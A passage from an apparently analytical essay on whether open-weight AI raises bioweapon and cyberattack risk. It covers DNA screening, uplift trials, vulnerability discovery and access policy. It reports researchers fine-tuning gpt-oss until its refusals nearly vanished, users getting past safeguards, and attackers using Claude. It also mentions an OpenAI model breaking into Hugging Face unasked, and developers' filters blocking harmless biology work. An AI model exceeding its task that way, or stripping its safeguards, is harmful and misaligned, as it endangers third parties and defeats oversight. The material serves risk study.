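The first defense is to stop the attacker from getting the materials. Companies make DNA to order, and many check their customers and compare each order against a list of dangerous sequences. Esvelt estimated that secure, universal screening could reduce unauthorized access more than a hundredfold. In 2022, the members of an industry group had agreed to screen, but it was easy to find companies outside the group.

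The US government made screening of synthetic DNA orders compulsory for some buyers on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that laboratories with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen their orders. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory will have to block unauthorized jobs. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover private laboratories or individuals, even though it is meant to guard against terrorism. Two bills before Congress might close that gap.

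*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, reported further reservations from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University. She said that the policy doesn't cover many existing DNA-printing machines, and that people can alter pathogens without ordering DNA. She called screening one tool among many and wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening so that they keep their access to the American market. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, hope that more than 80% of suppliers worldwide will screen both orders and customers by 2030. Even then, up to a fifth of suppliers might not do both, so they also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers would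 let an order through.

### Which defenses AI speeds up

AI already helps with screening, but design programs can also rewrite a dangerous protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar, which might hide it from older screening software. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a test of four screening programs whose makers had recently updated them to catch such designs. Two detected the rewritten sequences reliably even in short fragments, and further upgrades improved the other two. Google DeepMind has built a prototype that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents this as a way to make suppliers more confident about what they ship. The mark helps only if the designer's software adds it, which nobody can guarantee when people run and alter the software themselves.

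| Defense | What AI can speed up | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Recognizing disguised sequences | Laws that cover every supplier and buyer |
| Early detection | Spotting unusual growth in the data | Paying for regular sampling in many countries |
| Protective equipment | Some of the design work | Manufacturing and stockpiling |
| Cleaner indoor air | Very little | Safety studies, factories and installation |
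| Vaccines | Design, and parts of the testing | Human trials, production and delivery |

Most of the work is in the right-hand column. Designing the covid vaccine, for example, took two days out of about eleven months, so an AI that designed it instantly would have shortened the wait by less than 1%. AI could save more time by predicting which candidates will fail or by helping factories switch products, but people still have to make and deliver billions of doses.

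An attacker also has physical work to do, but far less than the defenders. He needs to succeed only once, in one small laboratory, whereas they need factories that can supply whole countries. If the same AI does the intellectual work for both, the attacker may have only a few weeks of work left when the defenders may still have most of a year.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that people should talk at least as much about how AI can expand the solutions as about how it adds to the threat. That is reasonable, because every extra infection prevented counts in the formula, and AI might lower the cost of preventing them. But respirators and lamps existed before these models, and governments have mostly lacked the will to buy them. It isn't obvious that more AI would change that.

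Restrictions on AI hinder some defenders. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026), a test of how well AI retrieves public data on viruses, had to use an old Anthropic model in one evaluation because the company had restricted biology on newer ones. According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests that its public model Claude Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because the filters were stopping too much harmless work. The company continued to block virology, which many defenders need. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), biomedical organizations can apply for access to Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards.

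### Test scores and laboratory success

AI now does well on written tests of virology. The best known, the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to suit their specialties, even though they could search the internet. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and did better than 94% of the experts.

Such a test measures the knowledge a model contains, which an attacker would still have to get out of it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI helps beginners with work they can do at a computer. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The researchers assigned another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds, to one or the other. Participants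 had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, they outperformed experts who had only the internet. The models alone often scored higher than the beginners using them, so the beginners were not using the models as well as they could have. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The sample was small and participants knew whether they had AI, but neither problem is likely to explain a fourfold difference.

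Laboratory work gave a different result. In the largest public trial so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) brought 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Without an instructor or a protocol, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the making of a virus, using a harmless stand-in. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' filters for dangerous requests switched off.

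Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI users did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and tended to get further through the other tasks before failing. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

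Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit or even a moderate handicap. But its results make a large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely. They also show that laboratory ability can't be inferred from test scores, since models that outscored virologists on tests did not give students a virologist's skills.

Many people took the result as proof that the novices were held back by a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only by doing a job. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked this by reading the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. They looked closely at one task that began with a choice participants could make entirely at a computer. According to the original count, 56 of the 60 AI users who got that far had asked for the right materials, and only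 12 of those 56 (21%) succeeded. The notebooks showed that many had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had started the hands-on part with a combination that could have worked, so the success rate among them may have been as high as 41%.

Bad advice from the models therefore caused some of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they expect a repeat of the trial to find more uplift. It probably would, but nobody has run one yet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, calls the laboratory evidence mixed and notes that AI seems to help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

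### What developers say about their own models

Anthropic sorts biological and chemical risk into two levels. A model at the lower level could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher level could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. In its September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic placed the model at the lower level, with some uncertainty. Anthropic had earlier written that this judgment was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for previous models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors."

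In the November tests of Mythos 5.2, teams worked on difficult biology projects, including one about viruses that infect only bacteria. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that repeating the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In the project on bacterial viruses, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without the model. But no plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" about which ideas were new and which details mattered.

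Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below the higher level but doubted that these methods would reveal in advance when a model would reach it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* criticized the September assessment on similar grounds and asked for larger human trials and independent ones. Both have a point, since Anthropic sells the model and also decides what counts as reaching the higher level.

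These assessments still weigh against the view that AI makes no difference, because a company has little reason to exaggerate a danger that obliges it to block paying customers. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, disclosed in September, in which Anthropic found scientists using Claude for worrying biological research. The company stopped them, though no law required it to. It could see the conversations only because Claude runs on computers it controls.

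### Tests of open-weight models

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that an open-weight model built for programming roughly matched human experts on two written tests of virology and dangerous pathogens. Other open-weight models did as well or better.

Refusals offer little protection in an open model, because users can train them away. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who had skilled engineers and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals almost to zero without making it less capable. Then they trained it on biology problems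 with access to a web browser.

The altered model scored below o3 on most of OpenAI's biology tests and about the same as o3 on a set of outside tests. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. It generally did slightly better than the other open models, which Wallace and colleagues had not given the same extra training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers judged the altered model to be below the "High" level, at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in making known biological threats.

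This is the right kind of test for an open release, because it measures what an attacker could turn the model into. The weaker part of OpenAI's reasoning was the comparison with other open models. If every developer releases models only slightly more dangerous than those already available, the total danger can rise a long way without any one decision looking reckless. If each release were 3% more dangerous than the last, 24 releases would double the danger. The result is also out of date, because Kimi K3, which came out eleven months later, is much stronger than gpt-oss.

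Refusal rates are a poor substitute for such a test. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's new open model refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over several kinds of harm. Those refusals may discourage casual misuse, but the figure describes the model as released, and an attacker could probably train the refusals away, as Wallace and colleagues did.

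Developers could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training several versions of a small model with 6.9 billion parameters, some of them without the 8% to 9% of training documents that might contain hazardous biology. The filtered models remained ignorant even after further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and they were no worse at unrelated subjects. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool.

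OpenAI used a milder filter for gpt-oss, which roughly halved some of the biology data, and Wallace and colleagues found that it had no clear effect on the model's biology scores. Strong filtering may work better, but a large model might infer some of the removed material from ordinary biology. If filtering worked in large models, it would be the best available answer to the misuse version of the objection for pathogens, since developers could publish nearly everything else.

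### Reasons to doubt the danger

Terrorists have very rarely attempted biological attacks, and most attempts have failed. The most important case is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and a graduate-trained virologist, Seiichi Endo, who started its biological weapons program in 1990. The cult's several biological attacks apparently killed nobody, but its nerve gas killed several people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at the army's biodefense laboratory had sent them.

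Skeptics can reasonably infer that engineering a pathogen is hard even for trained people, and that most violent groups prefer guns and explosives. Someone who wants to cause a pandemic also needs equipment, materials, time and secrecy, and AI supplies none of them. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* reports that quite a few scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient.

Esvelt draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Endo's career, which shows that one person can have both the skill and the wish to kill on a large scale. He thinks someone with Endo's training and resources would find the work much easier today. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, add that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so relying on inexperience for protection would be unwise. They work at SecureBio, a nonprofit Esvelt co-founded, as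 do some of the people who reanalyzed the laboratory trial. Jia, Bostock and Mak also have to explain why 93% of the internet-only group in that trial failed, despite free use of a well-equipped laboratory for eight weeks.

The rarity of attempts lowers the risk, but AI could still raise it. Suppose a group like Aum appears once every 30 years and has a 10% chance of success. The world can then expect one successful attack every 300 years. If AI raised the chance of success to 50%, the expected interval would fall to 60 years, even if no more people wanted to carry out an attack. These numbers are invented to illustrate the point. The history of failure is only partly comforting, because the groups failed largely for lack of competence, which AI might provide.

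### Whether the attacker keeps the advantage

Giving defenders the same AI does not currently close the gap. Once a contagious pathogen is spreading, the response depends on trials, factories and deliveries, which AI speeds up much less than design. Attackers therefore probably have the advantage at every level of AI access, as long as they can make a suitable pathogen. This could change if countries had clean indoor air, good respirators for essential workers and constant monitoring, which might stop most outbreaks before a vaccine was available, but these defenses would depend mainly on public spending.

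Openness adds little for defenders. The people who most need a powerful biology model work for vaccine makers, public health agencies, DNA suppliers and research laboratories. A developer can identify most of them and give them access without publishing the weights, though the complaints about blocked research show that developers have done this imperfectly. Everyone else can benefit from the defenders' work without having the model.

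It is harder to settle whether people could cause this harm without AI. If Esvelt is right, thousands of trained people could already make a dangerous virus if they knew which one to make, and withholding AI from them would prevent very little. AI could add to the danger by letting untrained people do the same work, or by helping experts find a pathogen that nobody knows about yet. The only large laboratory trial found no clear sign that 2025 models let untrained people do this work. Anthropic thinks its 2026 models can help them do some of it, but cannot yet replace the experts needed to find a new pathogen.

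The objection to open-sourcing AI is probably right about pathogens for any model that gives substantial help in the laboratory, but nobody has yet shown that an open model does. A developer that publishes a model's weights while waiting for proof takes a real risk, because it can't recall them. The defenses that would end the attacker's advantage will take years to build, and publishing a model does very little to speed that up.

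## Cyberattack

Altman hoped that well-meaning people with AI could contain the rest. This hope is most plausible in computer security, because defenders there can copy a fix at almost no cost.

Nearly all programs contain mistakes. Most of these mistakes are only a nuisance, but some let an outsider steal data, take control of a computer or shut it down. An attacker needs only one such flaw in any program or device the victim uses, while the defender has to worry about all of them, including those in software somebody else wrote.

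The defender has two advantages. A company can search its own program for flaws before selling it, using source code that outsiders may never see. A patch, or piece of corrected code, also works on every copy, so a few engineers can protect a billion phones. Searching first is harder with open-source programs such as Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, because attackers can read the same code, although many well-meaning people can read it too.

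### Patches that nobody installs

Both advantages depend on speed. Heartbleed, a flaw in software that protects web traffic, existed for almost two and a half years before researchers found it in 2014, by which time it affected about half a million supposedly secure servers. According to DARPA (2016), the US Defense Department's research agency, analysts estimated that such flaws lasted ten months on average before anyone found and patched them.

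A patch protects only the computers that have it installed. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that WannaCry exploited two months before the attack locked up more than 200,000 computers in May 2017. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* counts WannaCry among the most damaging cyberattacks of the past decade. The attack disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, and most of their infected computers ran a version of Windows for which the patch was free.

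Administrators often have understandable reasons to delay installing patches. A patch may stop an expensive scanner from working, or installing it may require switching off a machine that runs day and night. Some equipment never gets a patch because its manufacturer has gone out of business or stopped supporting it, and factory controllers can stay in service for twenty years or more. Waiting becomes more dangerous once a patch is out, because attackers can use it to work out roughly where the flaw was.

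A defender can find a flaw first and still lose to an attacker because customers haven't installed the patch. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model doesn't include this delay.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016, eight months after OpenAI's launch, DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas to test whether machines could attack and defend software without human help. Seven systems competed for more than eight hours. Each protected its own copies of programs that nobody had analyzed before and looked for flaws in its opponents' copies. The systems had to find and patch flaws within seconds. Teams lost points if a patch broke the program or slowed it down.

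Mayhem, built by a team from Pittsburgh, won the contest. It earned $2 million even though it crashed more than halfway through, Zurier (2016) reported in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*. It then competed against some of the world's best human hackers and came last, as the program's manager, Mike Walker, had more or less predicted.

Walker called the contest "clear proof of principle that machine-speed, scalable cyber defense is indeed possible" (quoted in DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016)). He also thought attackers still had structural advantages, but said automation might someday overcome them and give the defense "a chance at a fair fight."

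The DARPA contest was the best evidence the founders could have cited in 2016 for the idea that good machines would contain bad ones, but it was limited. DARPA had commissioned the programs for the contest, so they were simpler than real software. Each machine could also replace its own code immediately, without needing permission or waiting for a hospital to restart its computers, so the contest left out the slowest part of real defense.

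### Slayton on skill and management

OpenAI's critics mostly took the attacker's advantage for granted, as did many military planners. Rebecca Slayton, who studies science and technology at Cornell University, called the assumption that attackers dominate "dangerous and deeply misguided" in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017).

She granted that complexity helps attackers in principle. If both sides search at random for flaws in a huge system, defenders are unlikely to find every one before the attackers do. But defenders don't have to search at random, because they have complete access to their own systems, can check for common errors before they release a program, and can keep scanning and updating it afterward. She concluded that most successful attacks up to then had exploited poor management, and that attackers had looked strong partly because they had simpler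 goals.

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton also argued that measuring the balance requires counting what an operation is worth to each side as well as what it costs. The balance therefore depends on who is attacking whom, and for what purpose.

Her main example was Stuxnet, the program the United States and Israel used to sabotage centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. She estimated that it probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed Iran's nuclear program by less than three months. Breaking into the computers was easier than learning in detail how the plant worked. Engineers mostly pass on such knowledge by word of mouth, so the attackers needed human spies.

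Stuxnet shows that precise physical sabotage is hard, but many harmful attacks don't require precision. In 2021 criminals caused the shutdown of the largest fuel pipeline in the eastern United States without needing to understand its pumps. They locked the office computers of its operator, Colonial Pipeline, and the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution.

Slayton found that most of the cost to both attackers and defenders came from skilled people rather than technology. If that is right, AI could greatly change the balance between them, because it makes some of that skill cheap. Both sides would save on their largest expense, but an AI that finds flaws can't make managers install patches, and Slayton blamed managers for most failures of defense. Her argument was reassuring in 2017, when few people had the skill to attack well, but it is less reassuring once many people can rent that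 skill.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) found that scholars lean toward thinking attackers have the advantage over defenders, but have not reached a consensus. It suggested studying how AI would shift the current balance, which people can do without agreeing on what that balance is.

### Flaws that AI has found

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA ran a second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, this time with real open-source software and large language models. The organizers planted flaws in the software, and seven teams' systems tried to find and patch them without human help. The systems did not attack each other, as the machines in the 2016 contest had.

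In the final, the systems searched 54 million lines of code. They found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68% of the total), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37% and patched 25%. A patch took 45 minutes on average. A successful task cost about $152, whereas companies pay outside researchers from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a flaw.

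The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They wrote patches for 11 of these, all in Java programs, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. They patched none of the six in programs written in C, an older language that much of the world's basic software uses. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, describes the teams' real technical advances and the limitations that nobody has yet overcome.

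DARPA arranged for all seven teams to publish their systems as open source, so attackers got them too. This was the OpenAI founders' policy on a small scale, and it seems reasonable for tools that could patch most of the flaws they found.

Eight months later Anthropic chose the opposite policy for a much stronger system. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model which it did not plan to release publicly. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

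The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its strong security. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The developers have since patched both.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to make its model sound formidable, but others got similar results. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran Mythos Preview ten times against a simulated company network. In three of the runs it completed all 32 steps of an attack, which no model had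 done before. The institute had not yet tested it against well-defended networks with people watching for intruders, so the result mainly concerns organizations with weak security.

Some skeptics doubted that Mythos Preview was far ahead of other models. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies in which even small open models reproduced most of the analyses that Anthropic had showcased. But those flaws were already public, and recognizing a known flaw is easier than finding a new one in millions of lines of code. Epoch AI stresses that exploiting a flaw is a different ability from finding one, and Anthropic claimed that its model was better at both.

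### The queue for repairs

By late May, Mythos Preview and its users had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the partners' software. Anthropic wrote that the limit on progress in security had shifted from finding flaws to checking, reporting and patching them. It had separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Some of the volunteers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

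Progress since then has been uneven. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that its models have found in open-source software. On 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
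| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94% of the suspected flaws they reviewed, so most of the remaining tens of thousands are probably real too. But maintainers have patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic has reported to them. Anthropic had reported almost 1,500 by late May, and even if every patch had been for one of those, more than half would still have been open five months later. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because Anthropic misses some patches and some reports are wrong or unimportant. But they also count a flaw as patched as soon as the maintainers release a fix, even if nobody has installed it.

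In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found the low number of patches strange and complained that Anthropic withheld the details, in effect saying "trust us." Outsiders can't check most of the findings. Anthropic publishes a coded fingerprint of many of them, which lets anyone confirm later that it hasn't altered the record, but the fingerprints don't show how serious the flaws are.

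Other people may know about a flaw even if its finder keeps it secret. The security company VulnCheck identified 18 flaws that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people had evidently found the same ones. Criminals could find them too, and they wouldn't tell the maintainers.

Companies that repair their own code fix flaws faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, they used it with a weaker, public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The strongest model had led to fewer repairs in open-source projects after half a year. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to organization, since a business can change its own program, whereas an open-source repair usually has to go through a volunteer and a formal disclosure process. This is good evidence for Slayton's view.

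### Attacks that used AI

The public record contains much less about AI-assisted attacks than about flaws. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. The group succeeded in a few cases. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords that didn't work, which slowed the group down. A few months earlier, Anthropic had caught a criminal using Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand money from them.

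In both cases the attackers were using Anthropic's computers, so Anthropic noticed the attacks and could close the accounts. Nobody knows how many attackers run models on their own computers, so the documented cases probably understate the total. These cases do show that AI can already do much of the labor that Slayton considered an attacker's main cost.

The OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face is an example of the accident version of the objection, because nobody had told the model to attack that company. An AI that has escaped control can use the same security flaws as a criminal, so fixing them protects against both.

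So many serious flaws became public in October 2026 that people started calling the month "Black October." Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the point when the cyber risks of AI started to materialize. He noted that emergency teams were under strain, but took this as a sign that the system was working. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because it suspected hackers of stealing billions, though Lambert pointed out that the industry had a long history of thefts before AI was good at hacking.

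Developers usually publish a flaw together with its repair, so the surge in published flaws partly reflects defenders' work and doesn't necessarily mean a surge in attacks. Epoch AI examined 21 major organizations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, and also found a spike in the flaws they disclosed. It attributes some of the increase to flaws becoming easier to find, though there may be other causes.

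### HAWK

The clearest case of AI helping defenders involved HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that nobody was using yet. Computers use digital signatures to check that a website or message is genuine. Future quantum computers may be able to forge today's signatures, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was holding a competition for replacements. After two years of expert review, HAWK became one of nine third-round candidates in May 2026.

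Mythos Preview then found a weakness that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from one researcher who did not specialize in that branch of cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says the company told HAWK's designers in June and published the result on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. According to The Hacker News (2026), they confirmed the finding and said that the straightforward remedies, such as doubling the parameter sizes, would make HAWK uncompetitive.

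Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said the attack had not completely broken it. The versions intended for real use were still impractical to attack, but less secure than he had hoped. Several earlier attempts by human researchers had come very close. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) adds that a person reached similar results later the same week. The AI therefore seems to have supplied the last step of an attack that people had nearly worked out.

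The timing of the discovery mattered more than who made it first. Nobody depended on HAWK, so the defense was simply to withdraw the proposal. If the discovery had come ten years after governments adopted HAWK, engineers might have had to replace it in browsers, phones and bank cards all over the world, and some of those devices would never have received the replacement.

HAWK's designers and the institute had also published the method so that people would attack it before anyone relied on it. This kind of openness helped the defense here, and it didn't require publishing the AI that found the weakness. The outcome was good because the people with the strongest AI reported the weakness to the designers.

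HAWK is a favorable case, however, and flaws in software already in use are much harder to deal with. Anthropic asked what researchers should do if an AI broke an encryption method in current use. A patch could replace the method but would not protect secrets that somebody had already copied.

### Temporary and permanent advantages

AI may help attackers in the short term and defenders in the long term. The world's software contains many old flaws that people missed and AI can find, such as one that survived in OpenBSD for 27 years. Until defenders repair these flaws, attackers with equally good AI can exploit them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) thought this might happen and expected the transition to be tumultuous.

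Whether the advantage is temporary depends on what happens after people have dealt with the old flaws. Programmers keep making new ones. If they add λ flaws a year to the software in use, and each stays open for W years on average before people have installed the repair, the number open at any time settles at

$$L=\lambda\times W$$

Suppose programmers add 1,000 serious flaws a year. If each stays open for ten months, about 830 will be open at any time. If people install patches within two weeks of a flaw's release, the number falls to about 38. If developers also use AI to catch 90% of flaws before release, it falls to about four.

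This formula leaves out old flaws because people only have to repair them once. These flaws give attackers a temporary advantage, while λ and W determine how much advantage remains. AI can reduce λ by checking new code before anyone uses it, or by helping to rewrite old programs in languages that rule out common kinds of mistake. It could also increase λ if it writes so much new code that nobody checks it properly. W depends more on people, since somebody still has to test and install each patch.

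The average also doesn't show the worst cases. If a company patches its laptops within a day but never patches its old factory controllers, attackers have a lasting advantage against the controllers, however good the company's AI is. Patches also can't stop an employee from believing a convincing phone call. In these cases, attackers may keep their advantage unless someone replaces the equipment or changes the procedure.

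The temporary advantage may also return with each new model. After Mozilla had searched Firefox with one Claude model, a better one found more than ten times as many flaws. If the next model finds mistakes that Mythos Preview missed, defenders will have more old flaws to fix. A program contains a limited number of mistakes, so this must eventually end, but it could last for several generations of AI.

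I think the attacker's advantage is probably temporary for software that its owners maintain, but could be permanent for equipment that nobody maintains. Defending against pathogens is different, because defenders would mostly have to build lamps, respirators and factories before they could catch up. A cyberattack can also do terrible harm, especially to hospitals and power grids, but most victims can eventually restore their computers from backups.

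### What an open release does to a head start

A head start lets defenders use a new model before attackers have anything as good. It helps against old flaws because their number is limited, so each month of repairs leaves attackers fewer to use. But it can't remove a permanent advantage for attackers. If they will always be able to break into unpatched factory controllers, giving defenders the AI six months early only postpones the attacks by six months, unless people use the time to replace the controllers.

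An invented example shows how much the length of the head start can matter. Suppose a new model can find 10,000 old flaws, and a restricted group of defenders repairs 1,000 a month. Once the developer publishes the model, attackers can use it, but so can many more defenders, and repairs double to 2,000 a month.

If the developer publishes after one month, 9,000 flaws remain and defenders need another four and a half months to repair them. If one flaw left open for one month counts as one unit of danger, the total is about 20,000 units. If the developer waits six months, only 4,000 flaws remain, defenders finish in two months, and the total is 4,000 units. To do as well after only one month, the open release would have to make repairs about ten times as fast, instead of twice as fast. That seems unlikely while too few people are available to check and install repairs, but less unlikely if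 the model can write good patches for volunteers.

Defenders with access to Mythos Preview had less time than Anthropic expected. In June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. But at the end of April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already completed the British institute's 32-step attack in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Defenders keep their head start if OpenAI can block attackers from using its model, but that head start then depends on two companies instead of one.

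Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic had introduced in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses than earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. Anyone can now remove Kimi's safeguards and use it to look for the flaws that have not yet been fixed.

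Restricting access leaves many defenders without the most advanced tools. In June Anthropic gave access to about 150 organizations beyond the original 50 or so, but said that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. A small town's water company is unlikely to be among the first 200. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* predicted that the policy would give a temporary advantage mainly to well-resourced defenders. An open model would be available to the others, although those with no technical staff would still struggle to use it.

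A developer can widen access without publishing the weights. In October Anthropic opened a program with three levels of access for security professionals who apply. OpenAI at first limited its GPT-6 Cyber model to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). Companies that control access this way can admit more defenders each month and cut off those who turn out to be attackers.

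A model becomes safer to release as defenders repair the software flaws it can find. A model that would be reckless to publish this year might do little harm if published in three years, at least to people who install their updates. Existing flaws are therefore a reason to delay an open release, but only a lasting advantage for attackers could be a reason never to release the model.

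## Whether keeping AI closed would have prevented the harm

A laboratory that withholds a dangerous model protects people only if attackers can't soon get an equally good one elsewhere. Withholding also has the drawback of leaving the model with a few people whom no outsider can check. Several AI researchers made both points in early 2016, and their arguments for openness were better than those OpenAI's founders had given.

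Two of them, Ben Goertzel and Bill Hibbard, wrote the article and petition *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* with colleagues. They wanted everyone to know what AI was for and how it worked, and called for open source code as part of this. They argued that no company or government laboratory could match the range of people who contribute to a large open-source project such as Linux.

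### Leaks and open development

Goertzel co-founded OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the range of tasks that people can. Many readers of the petition told him that giving AGI to the public was dangerous. In *Transparent AGI*, Goertzel (2016) conceded that any particular AGI might be safer with a well-chosen group. But he thought the way people develop an AGI affects how it turns out, so the critics were wrong to treat it as fixed. He expected an open project to produce a more robust and beneficial AGI because its contributors would be more varied and would have no product to sell. He thought even harmless commercial goals would lead a company's researchers to overlook certain risks.

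AGI could cause harm in the hands of a malicious group, a group with narrow commercial or military aims, or a well-meaning group that made a mistake. Goertzel admitted that openness seems to make harm from a malicious group more likely. But if openness also leads to a better AGI, it makes the other two kinds of harm less likely, so critics who consider only malicious groups leave out much of the risk.

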